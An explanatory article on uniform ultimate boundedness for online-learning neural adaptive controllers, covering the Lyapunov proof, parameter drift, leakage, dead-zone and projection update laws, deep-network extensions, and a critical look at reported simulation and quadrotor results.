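# Uniform ultimate boundedness for controllers that keep learning online: what the Lyapunov proof certifies in a safety-critical plant, and what it leaves out

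## What is a controller that learns while it runs, and what does "ultimately bounded" mean?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers whose settings change while they operate. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, and two patients may respond differently to the same dose of anaesthetic. An adaptive controller adjusts to such variation as it runs, instead of relying on one fixed design to handle all of it. Many adaptive controllers now contain a neural network, a flexible mathematical function whose shape depends on a set of numbers called weights. In these designs, the weights keep changing for as long as the controller runs.

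The usual mathematical assurance for such a controller is a proof of uniform ultimate boundedness, or UUB. Roughly, this means that within some finite time the controller's error falls below a certain size and stays there. The error may never reach zero, and UUB by itself does not limit how large the error gets before then.

### The plant and the three parts of the controller

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a reactor or a patient. Its state, x, is its condition at a given moment. The operator or a higher-level computer supplies a reference, x_d, that the state should follow, and the tracking error is e = x − x_d. Feedback means measuring that error and acting on the plant to reduce it.

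Take the smallest plant that shows everything of interest, with one state and time in seconds:

dx/dt = w\*x + u + d

Here u is the controller's command, and w\* is a property of the plant whose value the controller is not given. Let w\* be 1, so that without control any deviation grows almost threefold every second. The last term, d, includes gusts and other disturbances, plus any part of the plant's behaviour that a multiple of x cannot represent. Suppose d never exceeds D = 0.2 in size.

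A learning controller for this plant issues the command

u = dx_d/dt − ke − ŵx

and changes its single weight ŵ by the rule

dŵ/dt = γxe.

The term −ke is fixed feedback, which pushes back in proportion to the error; here k = 2. The term −ŵx is the "network", reduced to one weight, and is meant to cancel the unknown dynamics w\*x. The remaining term, dx_d/dt, adjusts the command as the reference changes. If x is positive and the plant runs above its reference, ŵx probably underestimates the plant's upward push, so the update law raises ŵ, at a speed set by the learning rate γ. The network learns only from the tracking error and is never given correct outputs.

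Substituting the command into the plant gives an equation for the error:

de/dt = −ke + (w\* − ŵ)x + d

The middle term contains the weight error, w\* − ŵ. If that error were zero, the term would disappear and only feedback and disturbance would remain.

Real designs have the same structure but more variables and weights. In *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) write the dynamics of an aircraft as a known part F(x), a known matrix B(x) that multiplies the command, and an unknown part Δ(x). The network estimates Δ(x) as a weighted sum of fixed functions μ(x), and the command subtracts both F(x) and this estimate. The weights follow dŴ/dt = Γμeᵀ, which is the one-weight rule with vectors and matrices in place of numbers. In their simulated quadrotor, the network has 15 neurons feeding four outputs, for a total of 60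 weights. The controller's built-in model is crude and linear, and the network has to compensate for wind, ground effect, actuator lag and the missing nonlinear terms.

To save computation, Emami and colleagues usually adapt only the last layer of the network. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes newer designs that use deep networks and change the weights of every layer online.

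### Learned, scheduled and learning controllers

Engineers train most neural networks in use on recorded or simulated data, then freeze the weights before installing them. A controller built this way is a fixed function from measurements to commands. If its only input is the current state, it will always give the same command for the same state. Test results from before installation therefore describe the installed controller, at least while the plant stays the same.

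A learning controller's command depends on its current weights, which depend on everything that has happened since start-up. Two identical units installed in identical aircraft will differ after a month of different flights. Mathematically, the system's state includes the weights ŵ as well as x, and a stability proof has to cover both.

The distinction lies in how the network is run, so the same network can be used either way. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) describes two research communities that rarely talk to each other. One fits networks offline to whole recorded trajectories, with no guarantee about how the weights would behave on streaming data. The other updates the same kind of network online under a stability proof. NASA flew both kinds on a modified F-15B. According to Emami and colleagues, the first flights, in 1999, used networks with preset weights, and the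 flights that began in 2006 used a control law with a network that kept adapting in the air.

Gain scheduling, an older technique, falls between a fixed controller and one that learns. A gain-scheduled controller changes its settings in operation, but it reads them from a table that engineers filled in beforehand, indexed by a measured quantity such as airspeed or altitude. In the small example, a schedule would supply ŵ as a fixed function of airspeed. This works well as long as airspeed determines w\*. If ice on the wing changes w\* at the same airspeed, the table still gives the old value, and the controller doesn't use the error to correct it. The advantage of a table is that engineers can inspect every entry before the first flight. A learning controller has a rule for changing the weights instead of a table, so engineers have to rely heavily on a theorem about which values the weights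 can reach.

### The definition

It is easiest to start without learning. Suppose that the reference is zero and the weight happens to be perfect. Then the error equation shrinks to

dx/dt = −kx + d, with |d| ≤ D.

The feedback pulls x towards zero with strength k|x| and the disturbance pushes with strength D at most. The pull wins whenever |x| is larger than D/k, which is 0.1 with the numbers above. Solving the equation gives the whole history: for a start of size a,

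|x(t)| ≤ D/k + (a − D/k)e^(−k(t − t₀)).

The second term dies away, so x ends up within D/k, give or take a margin that shrinks to nothing. The margin matters for the definition. If d sits at its maximum and x starts above 0.1, then x creeps down towards 0.1 for ever and never quite gets there. For any bound b slightly larger than D/k, however, there is a definite arrival time:

T(a, b) = (1/k) ln[(a − D/k)/(b − D/k)]

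If the state starts at 1, it is below 0.2 after 1.1 seconds, below 0.11 after about 2.3 seconds and below 0.101 after 3.4 seconds. Schuster's *Nonlinear Systems and Control* (2024) does the same calculation with k = 1 and a sinusoidal disturbance.

The general definition, again as Schuster states it, goes in this order. There are positive numbers b and c that do not depend on the starting time t₀. For every a between 0 and c there is a time T(a, b), which does not depend on t₀ either, such that

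‖x(t₀)‖ ≤ a implies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ b for all t ≥ t₀ + T(a, b).

The number b is the ultimate bound. For a learning controller, x in this definition usually stands for the tracking error and the weight error together, so the radius a also limits the initial weight error.

The definition fixes b first, and the same b must hold for every starting state in the set. The standard textbook, *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems* by Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek, is looser and introduces the bound only after the starting state. Read literally, that would allow a different bound for each starting state, and any plant whose state stays finite would then qualify.

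"Uniform" means that the same T must work for every starting time. A plant whose damping fades with age, dx/dt = −x/(1 + t), fails this requirement. Its state always goes to zero, but shrinking from 1 to 0.1 takes 9(1 + t₀) seconds, where t₀ is the starting time in seconds. That is nine seconds for a disturbance at start-up and about nine hours for one that strikes an hour later. T may still differ between plants and between tunings.

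"Ultimate" means that the bound b applies only from t₀ + T onwards. A bound on the period before that is a separate property, called uniform boundedness, and is usually larger. Many proofs establish both properties. The definition does not require b to be small, or even smaller than a. A theorem that proves UUB without giving a formula for b shows little more than that some bound exists.

### How it compares with other kinds of stability

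Control theory has several neighbouring notions that are easy to confuse with this one. In the table, zero is the desired state.

| Property | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The state stays as close to zero as anyone demands, provided it starts close enough. | For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(t₀)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ t₀ |
| Asymptotic stability | The state is stable and also converges to zero. | Stability, and ‖x(t₀)‖ < δ implies x(t) → 0 |
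| Input-to-state stability | The effect of the start dies out, and the size of the disturbance limits what remains. | ‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(t₀)‖, t − t₀) + g(largest ‖d‖ so far) |
| Forward invariance | A state that starts inside a set M never leaves it. | x(t₀) ∈ M implies x(t) ∈ M for all t ≥ t₀ |
| UUB | After a finite time the state stays within a fixed distance of zero. | ‖x(t₀)‖ ≤ a implies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ b for all t ≥ t₀ + T(a, b) |

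In the third row, the function β falls to zero as time passes, and g is zero when there is no disturbance and grows as the disturbance does.

Lewis and colleagues point out that UUB is weaker than plain stability in one respect, because starting closer to zero does not make the bound any smaller. Their example is the van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit model that is UUB even though it settles into a permanent cycle of fixed size.

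Engineers often prove asymptotic stability for a plant without disturbances, but the same plant can diverge when a disturbance is present. Schuster gives the example dx/dt = −3x + (1 + 2x²)d. With d = 0, the state converges to zero exponentially from any starting point. With a constant d = 1 and a start at x = 2, it goes to infinity in about 0.4 seconds. Input-to-state stability rules this out. Sontag, who introduced the notion in 1989, describes it informally as requiring that small inputs have small effects and that the overshoot along the way is also small. The plant dx/dt = −kx + d is input-to-state stable with g(D) = D/k, so halving the disturbance halves the remaining error. UUB alone does not specify how b scales with the disturbance.

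When people say that a system "stays within limits", they usually mean forward invariance. It holds from the first instant and does not imply convergence. In the example without learning, any band |x| ≤ r with r at least 0.1 is forward invariant, because at the edge of the band the feedback is at least as strong as the disturbance. With learning switched on, the weight error also pushes on the state, so this simple argument is no longer enough.

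### Why the error does not go to zero

In the example, the feedback is zero at x = 0, so dx/dt = d there. Unless the disturbance happens to be zero at that moment, the state moves away again, whatever the value of k. Lewis and colleagues call asymptotic stability extremely difficult to achieve in practice for this reason, and they adopt UUB as the working objective throughout their book.

An imperfect network has the same effect as a disturbance. Patil defines the ideal weights as those that best fit the unknown dynamics over a bounded set of states, with a small penalty on large weights. The approximation error is the error that remains with those weights. A larger network can reduce it, but a finite network generally can't eliminate it, and every ultimate bound in Patil's paper grows with it. In the one-weight plant, this error is part of d.

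The ratio D/k also appears in much larger systems. *VPD-Centric Cascading Control with Neural Network Optimization for Energy-Efficient Climate Management* (2026) gives an informal UUB theorem for a greenhouse controller that regulates how strongly the air draws moisture from the leaves. The numerator of the theorem's ultimate bound contains the largest disturbance and a term for how far the weights can move in one update, and the denominator is the smallest feedback gain. Allowing larger weight updates therefore raises the bound, as larger disturbances from the weather do.

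Some controllers have a stronger guarantee than ultimate boundedness. *Lyapunov-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN) Adaptive Control* (2025) proves that the tracking error of an online-learning controller converges to zero if the initial errors lie within a set small enough to keep the state where the analysis applies. Emami and colleagues find that adaptive neural controllers mostly achieve only ultimate boundedness, and that anything stronger requires extra assumptions or an extra robust term in the command. That term often switches abruptly with the sign of the error. In their quadrotor simulation, the switching made the motor commands oscillate at high frequency, which strains real actuators.

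### Who relies on the theorem

Designers are the first to use UUB, as a test that a proposed update law has to pass before anyone simulates it. They choose the law dŵ/dt = γxe because it makes the weight-error term cancel in the proof.

A deployer, who installs and tunes the controller in a particular plant, needs to know b in degrees or millimetres and T in seconds for the gains in use. These numbers are often missing. Emami and colleagues remark that engineers typically set the feedback gain and the learning rate by trial and error, so they may never have calculated the bound for the values in the running plant.

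The certifier, such as an aviation authority or an independent assessor, has the hardest job of the three. The algebra can be checked in an afternoon, but the theorem holds only if its assumptions about the physical plant are true. In the one-weight example, the certifier has to ask where the figure D = 0.2 came from and whether it will still hold after five years of wear.

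## How does the Lyapunov argument bound the error and the weights?

Comparing feedback with disturbance gave the bound D/k for a controller that does not learn. That comparison fails once the weight error also acts on the state, because nobody can measure the weight error without knowing the ideal weights. The Lyapunov argument instead uses one energy-like number, V, that combines the state error and the weight error. If V must fall whenever it is large, neither error can grow without limit.

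### The derivation

Take a plant with one state and a network with any number of weights. Let the reference be zero, so that the tracking error is x itself:

dx/dt = f(x) + u + d

The function f is unknown. In terms of the network's fixed functions φ(x), its ideal weights W\* and the approximation error ε(x), it is

f(x) = W\*ᵀφ(x) + ε(x)

Let δ be the largest value that |ε + d| can take; it replaces the D of the earlier example. The controller and its update law are

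u = −kx − Ŵᵀφ(x)

dŴ/dt = γ(φ(x)x − σŴ).

The new term, −σŴ, is leakage. It pulls every weight back towards zero, at a rate that the designer sets through σ. Write W̃ = W\* − Ŵ for the weight error. Putting the command into the plant gives

dx/dt = −kx + W̃ᵀφ + ε + d.

The Lyapunov function adds the squares of the two errors:

V = x²/2 + |W̃|²/(2γ)

No instrument can read V on a running plant, because it contains W\*. The proof needs only an upper limit on its rate of change. Since W\* is constant, dW̃/dt = −dŴ/dt, and the product rule gives

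dV/dt = −kx² + xW̃ᵀφ + x(ε + d) − W̃ᵀφx + σW̃ᵀŴ.

The term xW̃ᵀφ appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. It multiplies an unmeasurable weight error by the state, and no choice of k could have dominated it for every possible weight error. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* interprets the term physically as an exchange of energy between the state error and the weight error, with no energy created.

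Two terms of uncertain sign remain, and completing the square limits each of them:

x(ε + d) ≤ (k/2)x² + δ²/(2k)

W̃ᵀŴ = W̃ᵀ(W\* − W̃) ≤ −|W̃|²/2 + |W\*|²/2

The first line follows from (k|x| − δ)² ≥ 0 and the second from |W̃ − W\*|² ≥ 0. Together they give

dV/dt ≤ −(k/2)x² − (σ/2)|W̃|² + δ²/(2k) + (σ/2)|W\*|².

The two negative terms are k times the first part of V and σγ times the second. Replacing both factors by the smaller one leaves an inequality in V alone:

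dV/dt ≤ −αV + β, with α = min(k, σγ) and β = δ²/(2k) + σ|W\*|²/2

Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, reach the same form for a scalar plant whose controller has an extra cubic feedback term. Its solution is

V(t) ≤ β/α + [V(t₀) − β/α]e^(−α(t − t₀)).

Because x²/2 is never larger than V, the error ends up within √(2β/α), with the same kind of vanishing margin as in the case without learning. In the same way, the weight error ends up within √(2γβ/α). For a start outside a slightly larger bound b, the arrival time is now

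T = (1/α) ln[(V(t₀) − β/α)/(b²/2 − β/α)]

T depends on the starting time only through the size of the initial errors, so the bound is uniform and meets the definition of UUB.

### The running example

The example plant now gets a simpler unknown: a constant push W\* = 5, such as a steady heat load, in place of a multiple of x. The network shrinks to one adjustable constant, φ = 1. The closed loop is then linear, which makes it easy to compute the true behaviour and compare it with the bound. The remaining numbers are k = 2, δ = 0.2, σ = 0.01 and γ = 100, and both x and Ŵ start at zero:

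dx/dt = 5 − 2x − Ŵ + d

dŴ/dt = 100x − Ŵ

Here α = min(2, 1) = 1 and β = 0.01 + 0.125 = 0.135, so the ultimate bound on the error is √0.27 ≈ 0.52. With learning switched off, Ŵ stays at zero and the error settles at up to 5.2/2 = 2.6. If the plant had started at x = 3 instead, the error would be below 0.6 within 4.6 seconds, according to the formula for T.

The true error is smaller than the bound. Without a disturbance, x climbs to 0.44 in the first 0.15 seconds, while the weight overshoots to about 8. The oscillation dies out after about three seconds, leaving x at 0.049 and Ŵ at 4.9. From then on, no disturbance within ±0.2 can push x beyond about 0.13, so the bound is about four times the largest long-run error. It is much closer to the initial peak, which reaches 0.46 if d stays at 0.2 throughout. In this example, the bound holds from the start because V begins at 0.125, which is below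 β/α.

Leakage acting on the ideal weight contributes 0.125 of the 0.135 in β. Halving the disturbance would lower the bound only from 0.52 to 0.50, whereas an ideal weight of 10 would raise it to 1.0. The designer of a real controller does not know W\*, so the state ends up in a ball of unknown radius, which Karafyllis and Krstic (2023) name as the main drawback of leakage in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain*. Retuning k and σ doesn't help much, because the bound never falls below |W\*|/√γ, which is 0.5 here. Only a larger learning rate lowers that floor, and it has disadvantages that this formula leaves out.

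The proof bounds the weight error by |W̃| ≤ 5.2, so the estimate Ŵ may lie anywhere between −0.2 and 10.2, a range that includes its starting value of zero.

### Why the weights need holding back

Leakage makes this example worse. With σ = 0 and a constant disturbance, the error would go to zero and Ŵ would settle at 5 + d. Designers include leakage to prevent problems that can arise in other plants.

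Set σ = 0 in the derivation and the weight error disappears from the right-hand side:

dV/dt ≤ −(k/2)x² + δ²/(2k)

Whenever |x| is below δ/k, the right-hand side is positive, no matter how large the weight error is. The inequality therefore allows V to keep rising forever while x stays small, with all of the increase coming from the weight error.

The function φ decides whether this happens. With φ = 1, every deviation of x corrects the weight in one direction or the other, and nothing drifts. The plant of the previous section, dx/dt = w\*x + u + d with w\* = 1, has φ = x. Its plain update law at zero reference is dŵ/dt = γx², which is never negative. Suppose that d stays at 0.2. The weight could stop only if x stayed at zero, which the disturbance prevents, so it never stops growing. As it grows, x follows 0.2/(1 + ŵ) closely, and putting this into the update law gives

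(1 + ŵ)³ ≈ 1 + 3γd²t = 1 + 12t.

The ideal value of the weight is 1, but it reaches about 34 after an hour, 100 after a day and over 700 after a year. Meanwhile the tracking error shrinks, to 0.002 after the first day, so an operator who watches only the error will think control is improving.

Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, prove the general version for scalar plants in which φ vanishes at x = 0. Under a constant disturbance, the error goes to zero if and only if the weight goes to infinity. They also show that this growth can do harm, because if the disturbance suddenly reverses after the weight has grown, the command can change arbitrarily fast.

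A lag left out of the model is another danger. Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, study an unstable plant with a small lag of this kind. With the growth rate of 4 and lag of 0.05 used in their simulations, a constant feedback gain stabilises the plant only if it lies between 4 and 16. In a design of this kind the weight acts as the feedback gain, so a disturbance that keeps pushing the weight up will eventually take it past the upper limit.

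Simulations show the same growth in more complex cases. In one by Karafyllis and Krstic, the single estimate keeps rising throughout the run under a sinusoidal disturbance but levels off without it. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports a controller that regulates its plant very well under a persistent disturbance while its four adjustable parameters grow without bound.

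Control engineers call this parameter drift. Lewis and colleagues prove that the plain law keeps the weights bounded if φ is persistently exciting, meaning that it varies enough to probe every direction in weight space. A deployer can rarely count on that, because φ varies little when the plant is held steady at its set point. The usual remedy is to change the update law.

### Leakage, error-scaled leakage, dead zone and projection

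The derivation above uses leakage, also called σ-modification, which doesn't require knowing a bound on the disturbance or the ideal weights in advance. Yucelen, Sarsilmaz and Yildirim (2024), in *Symbiotic Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, choose it over projection for this reason, but note that strong leakage slows learning.

Leakage leaves an offset even when there is no disturbance. In the running example, it causes the entire offset of 0.049. The offset can be larger when the network has to stabilise an unstable plant. As x approaches zero, the weight decays, the plant becomes unstable again, and x moves away from zero until the error is large enough to sustain the weight. Karafyllis and Krstic calculate the resting points for such a plant. With their simulation values, an unknown growth rate of 3 and a feedback gain of 1, the state rests about 0.31 away from its target without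 any disturbance. A sharper proof would not remove the offset, because it is a property of the controlled plant.

Leakage can also fail to keep the error bounded when the model omits a lag. In Ioannou and Kokotovic's simulations with a fast-moving reference, the error diverged at σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.06 but stayed bounded at σ = 0.08. With a slower reference and a lag of 0.08 instead of 0.05, the error diverged for every σ tested.

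Error-scaled leakage, or e-modification, aims to remove the calm-day bias. Narendra and Annaswamy (1987), in *A new adaptive law for robust adaptation without persistent excitation*, proposed it in response to Ioannou and Kokotovic's work. It multiplies the leakage by the size of the error:

dŴ/dt = γ(φx − κ|x|Ŵ)

The pull towards zero fades as tracking improves. In the running example the offset of 0.049 disappears under a constant disturbance. Lewis and colleagues build their main one-layer theorem on this law. They show that V falls whenever the tracking error exceeds

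(κW_B²/4 + δ)/k,

where W_B is an assumed upper bound on the ideal weights, or whenever the weight error exceeds a similar threshold. With κ = 0.01 and W_B = 5, the running example gives a threshold of 0.13 for the tracking error.

The threshold of 0.13 is not an ultimate bound on x. The example starts at x = 0 with a weight error of 5, inside both thresholds, and x still rises above 0.4 within a fraction of a second. V is guaranteed to fall only outside the thresholds. Inside them it can rise, and weight error can turn into tracking error. A strict bound is set by the smallest level set of V that encloses both thresholds, and here it is more than five times larger than 0.13. Lewis and colleagues call their figures practical bounds and expect only very small excursions beyond them. A certifier who finds such a figure in a safety argument should check whether it is a threshold or a strict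 bound.

A dead zone switches learning off while |x| ≤ δ/k, where the disturbance can account for the whole error. The designer must know a bound on the disturbance to set the zone's width, because the weights keep drifting if the zone is too narrow, and accuracy falls if it is too wide. Sanei and French note that the error generally stays somewhere in the zone even after the disturbance has gone.

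Projection does not change the update law until the weights reach the edge of a region chosen in advance, and then it removes the outward part of the update. If W\* lies inside the region, this correction never increases V, and the rest of the proof holds. If W\* lies outside, Ŵ cannot reach it. With a limit of 4 in the running example, Ŵ would stop at 4 and the error would settle at up to 0.6, which is larger than the bound with leakage.

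Choosing the limit is the difficulty in practice. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection stopped the drift in experiments, but that no well-defined procedure exists for setting the limit. It suggests, as one method, running several experiments without projection to see how far the parameters travel, which may be acceptable on a test stand but hardly on a patient.

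The last column of the table shows each law applied to the drifting plant above, with d constant at 0.2, γ = 100, and both x and ŵ starting at zero.

| Update law | What the designer must know first | Main cost | Weight and error in the drifting plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: γφx | Nothing, but φ must stay persistently exciting | Weights may grow without limit | 100 and 0.002 after a day, still growing |
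| Leakage: γ(φx − σŴ), σ = 0.01 | Nothing to run it; the size of W\* to calculate the bound | Bias towards zero weights, even without a disturbance | 1.0 and 0.10 |
| Error-scaled leakage: γ(φx − κ‖x‖Ŵ), κ = 0.01 | The same | Bias remains while the error does; quick estimates of the bound can mislead | 4.0 and 0.04 |
| Dead zone: γφx, only while ‖x‖ > δ/k = 0.1 | A bound on disturbance and approximation error | No learning from small errors | 1.5 and 0.08 |
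| Projection: γφx, stopped at a limit of 5 | A region that contains W\* | Weights can drift to the edge; failure to track if W\* lies outside | 5.0 and 0.03 |

In this plant, x settles at 0.2/(1 + ŵ), so a smaller final error always means a larger weight. A designer who ranked the methods by tracking error alone would choose the plain law, which has the largest weight.

Sanei and French compare the dead zone and projection by the sum of the largest values of the state, the command and the command's rate of change, taken over the worst plant and disturbance in a given class. If the assumed limit on the weights is conservative enough, the dead zone gives the smaller sum. If the assumed disturbance bound is conservative enough, projection does, at least when the uncertainty about the plant is large enough. In both cases the ratio between the two sums can grow without limit. The better choice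 therefore depends on which of the two bounds the designer knows more accurately, and padding a bound "to be safe" can worsen performance.

Designers also combine the methods. In *Geometric Adaptive Control with Neural Networks for a Quadrotor UAV in Wind Fields*, Bisheban and Lee (2019) use leakage inside a projection region, assume bounds on the weights, and prove UUB for a quadrotor. They then flew the quadrotor indoors in wind from an industrial fan.

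The 2023 design by Karafyllis and Krstic lets the designer choose the final size of the error without needing a bound on the disturbance or the unknown parameters. It does this with a dead zone and a single adjustable gain that rises until the plant state enters the chosen region. The gain never decreases, and its final value depends on the unknown quantities. The controller adjusts only this gain and does not try to identify the plant. The result covers plants in which the uncertainty enters through the same channel as the command.

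### Where the argument came from

The proof grew out of adaptive control for linear plants. In 1982, Ioannou and Kokotovic wrote that global stability had been an open problem for almost two decades and had only recently been solved. Those solutions assumed that the model's order was at least the plant's true order, and researchers spent the next few years modifying the update laws for less ideal conditions. Peterson and Narendra published a dead zone in 1982, the same year as Ioannou and Kokotovic's report on leakage, and error-scaled leakage followed in 1987.

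Neural networks entered the field at about the same time, and Narendra was again among the founders. Lewis and colleagues remark that most papers on neural control of robots left out stability proofs and relied on simulation. They list Polycarpou and Ioannou's 1991 work, which used projection, among the exceptions. In 1995 Lewis, Liu and Yeşildirek published the one-layer robot controller discussed above. Its weights can start at zero, so it begins as an ordinary feedback controller and needs no prior training. The same year, *Stable adaptive neural control of nonlinear systems* (Polycarpou and Weaver, 1995) removed the need for a known bound on the approximation error and proved semi-global UUB, which means the designer can make the set of permitted starting points as large as required, though not infinite.

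### What the proof assumed

Each step of the derivation relied on something about the plant or the controller:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The command acts on the plant immediately, with known strength and without limits, through the same channel as f and d. | Putting u into the plant equation, where Ŵᵀφ offsets f |
| The plant has no further dynamics, such as actuator lag. | V contains only x and W̃ |
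| The controller knows x exactly at every instant. | Both u and the update law use the true x |
| Ideal weights exist, are finite and do not change. | dW̃/dt = −dŴ/dt, and the term σ‖W\*‖²/2 in β |
| The network is linear in its weights. | The weight error enters as W̃ᵀφ, which the update law can cancel |
| The sum ε + d never exceeds δ at any state the plant visits. | Completing the square in x |
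| The bound δ does not depend on the weights or the command. | β is a constant |
| The gains k, γ and σ are positive constants. | The formula for α; a changing γ would add a term to dV/dt |
| The weights follow the update law continuously, without sampling or interruption. | Differentiating V |
| The reference is constant, or the controller knows its rate of change and can add it to the command. | The error equation has no extra term |
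| The initial errors are finite and, if the network is accurate only locally, small enough to keep the plant in that region. | V(t₀), and the use of δ at all later times |

Engineers can check some of these, such as sensor accuracy, actuator lag and sampling rate, on a test bench. The ideal weights and the approximation error are harder to check, because measurements of the plant's motion give only the sum f(x) + d. How that sum divides among W\*ᵀφ, ε and the disturbance d depends on the choice of network and the range of states over which it must be accurate.

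## Do the proofs extend to deep networks and to controllers trained on reward?

The update law in the Lyapunov proof cancels the weight-error term W̃ᵀφ only because the network is linear in its weights. In a deep network, each layer passes its output through a nonlinear function into the next layer. The effect of an inner weight depends on the weights in the later layers, so the exact cancellation fails.

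Two weights in series are enough to show this. Take the plant with the constant push of 5 and replace the single weight Ŵ by a product v̂ŵ. Let both ideal weights be √5 ≈ 2.24, so that their product is 5, and write ṽ and w̃ for the two weight errors. The error in the network's output is

v\*w\* − v̂ŵ = ŵṽ + v̂w̃ + ṽw̃.

The controller has v̂ and ŵ, so the update laws dv̂/dt = γŵx and dŵ/dt = γv̂x cancel the first two terms in dV/dt, as before. No update law can cancel the ṽw̃ term, because both factors are unknown.

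### Expanding the network in its weights

The usual remedy treats a network of any depth in the same way. A first-order expansion around the current weights θ̂ gives

Φ(x, θ\*) − Φ(x, θ̂) = Φ′(x, θ̂)θ̃ + R.

Φ′ is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how strongly each output responds to a small change in each weight. The controller can compute it at every instant from the current weights. The law dθ̂/dt = ΓΦ′ᵀe, where Γ is a matrix of learning rates, updates every layer at once and cancels the first-order term. The remainder R adds to the approximation error and the disturbance. In *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*, Patil, Le and colleagues (2025) derive this law for residual networks, in which a shortcut adds each block's input to its output.

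Unlike an ordinary disturbance, the remainder grows with the weight error. Nino, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Online ResNet-Based Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Target Tracking*, use the bound

‖R‖ ≤ ρ₀(‖κ‖)‖θ̃‖²,

where κ collects the positions and velocities of the plant and its reference, and ρ₀ is a quadratic polynomial. The remainder therefore stays bounded only if the weight error and the plant's state do. The proof deals with the state by restricting the starting point and the gains, and with the weights by projection. If projection keeps the weights within a radius θ̄ that also contains the ideal weights, the weight error can never exceed 2θ̄.

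Leakage alone would not be enough to offset the remainder. In the two-weight example, leakage contributes −(σ/2)‖θ̃‖² to dV/dt, while the remainder can contribute up to |x|‖θ̃‖²/2. With σ = 0.01, the remainder can outweigh the leakage term when |x| exceeds 0.01.

The resulting bound can be very loose. Suppose projection keeps the two weights within a radius of 4. The weight error is then at most 8 and the remainder at most 32, although the push the network must cancel is only 5. Treating the remainder as a disturbance gives an error bound of about 16, whereas with the network switched off the error settles at 2.6 or less. With γ = 100, no disturbance or leakage, and a start at x = 0 and v̂ = ŵ = 0.1, the actual error never exceeds 0.51 and goes to zero. The function x²/2 + (v̂ŵ − 5 ln v̂ŵ)/(2γ) proves this, but it is tailored to this pair of weights, and nobody has an equivalent for a network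 with twenty layers.

Projection also makes boundedness weaker evidence about learning. Within a radius of 4, the product v̂ŵ is at most 8, so x ends up within 6.6 of zero under any update law, even one with its sign reversed. When projection limits the network's output and fixed feedback stabilises the rest of the plant, a UUB theorem without a useful figure for b is no evidence that the update law works.

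Matsuno and Cheah (2025), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian*, raise the common objection that the designer often cannot know a suitable region in advance. Nino and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the ideal weights as the best ones inside whatever region the designer picks. This is legitimate, but they acknowledge that it gives up any guarantee about how accurate those weights are. A badly chosen region then leads to a larger approximation error.

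They also assume a strictly convex fitting criterion, so that only one set of weights is best. Ordinary networks conflict with this assumption because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. In a ball-shaped region, a unique best set would have to make all the neurons in a layer identical. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* notes that a penalty on large weights can restore uniqueness but reduces accuracy. The boundedness proof still works if several sets are equally good, because it needs only some fixed set of ideal weights.

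### Simulations and flights

Patil and colleagues report the largest improvement, 64%, from a simulated plant with ten states and unknown dynamics built from random combinations of functions such as sines and cubes. The residual network has 20 hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the comparison network is the same without the shortcuts. For each network they drew 10,000 sets of initial weights, simulated ten seconds with each set, and kept the run with the lowest cost. The reported improvement compares these two best runs, not averages over all 10,000. The residual network's tracking error was 63.93% lower and its approximation error 64.77% lower.

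The comparison network hardly learned, which Patil and colleagues attribute to vanishing gradients. The Jacobian entries for the early layers become so small that those weights barely change. The two-weight example has the same weakness, since v̂ and ŵ never leave zero if both start there. The comparison network's initial weights made the problem worse. They ranged from −0.05 to 0.05, so each layer of ten neurons typically shrinks a signal about elevenfold, and twenty layers shrink it by about twenty orders of magnitude. Larger initial weights might have closed much of the performance gap.

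On hardware the gap was much smaller. Nino and colleagues flew a Freefly Astro quadrotor outdoors around a 15 m by 5 m figure-eight for 360 seconds. Tracking error with the residual network was 4.76% lower than with a plain deep network, 8.75% lower than with a fixed proportional-derivative controller that had no network, and 22.81% lower than with a shallow adaptive network. By these figures, the shallow network's error was about 18% higher than the proportional-derivative controller's. Nino and colleagues report no repeat flights, so wind could account for a difference of 5%. Each network also had its own learning rate and weight limit.

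*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of two related designs that allow for randomness. The design feeds the last 20 measurements into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The researchers used it to fly the same model of quadrotor for 240 seconds without a baseline controller. The error peaked at about 1.5 m, settled to between 0.1 and 0.3 m after ten seconds, and had a root-mean-square value of 0.2175 m. The transformer's computation time limited commands to about 20 Hz, although the control loop was set to 50 Hz.

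*LyLA-Therm* (Akbari, Patil and Dixon, 2025) adds random noise to the weight updates, following the Langevin equation for particles in a warm fluid. The noise weakens as the tracking error shrinks, so the network explores more weights early on. In 30-second simulations of a five-state plant, three versions cut the tracking error by about 20%. The noise may not be the reason, because by the published formula the noisy controllers also add a feedback term to the command. For this network of 995 weights, that term is at least 134 times the error, on top of the baseline's feedback of 100 times the error.

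| Design | Plant | Baseline | Runs | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | Simulated, 10 states | Same network without shortcuts | Best of 10,000 for each | 64% lower |
| Residual network | Quadrotor, outdoors | Fixed controller, shallow network, plain deep network | One 360 s experiment | 8.75%, 22.81% and 4.76% lower |
| Transformer | Quadrotor, outdoors | None | One flight of 240 s | 0.2175 m |
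| Langevin updates | Simulated, 5 states | Same kind of network without noise | One 30 s run for each of four controllers | 0.058–0.059 against 0.073 |

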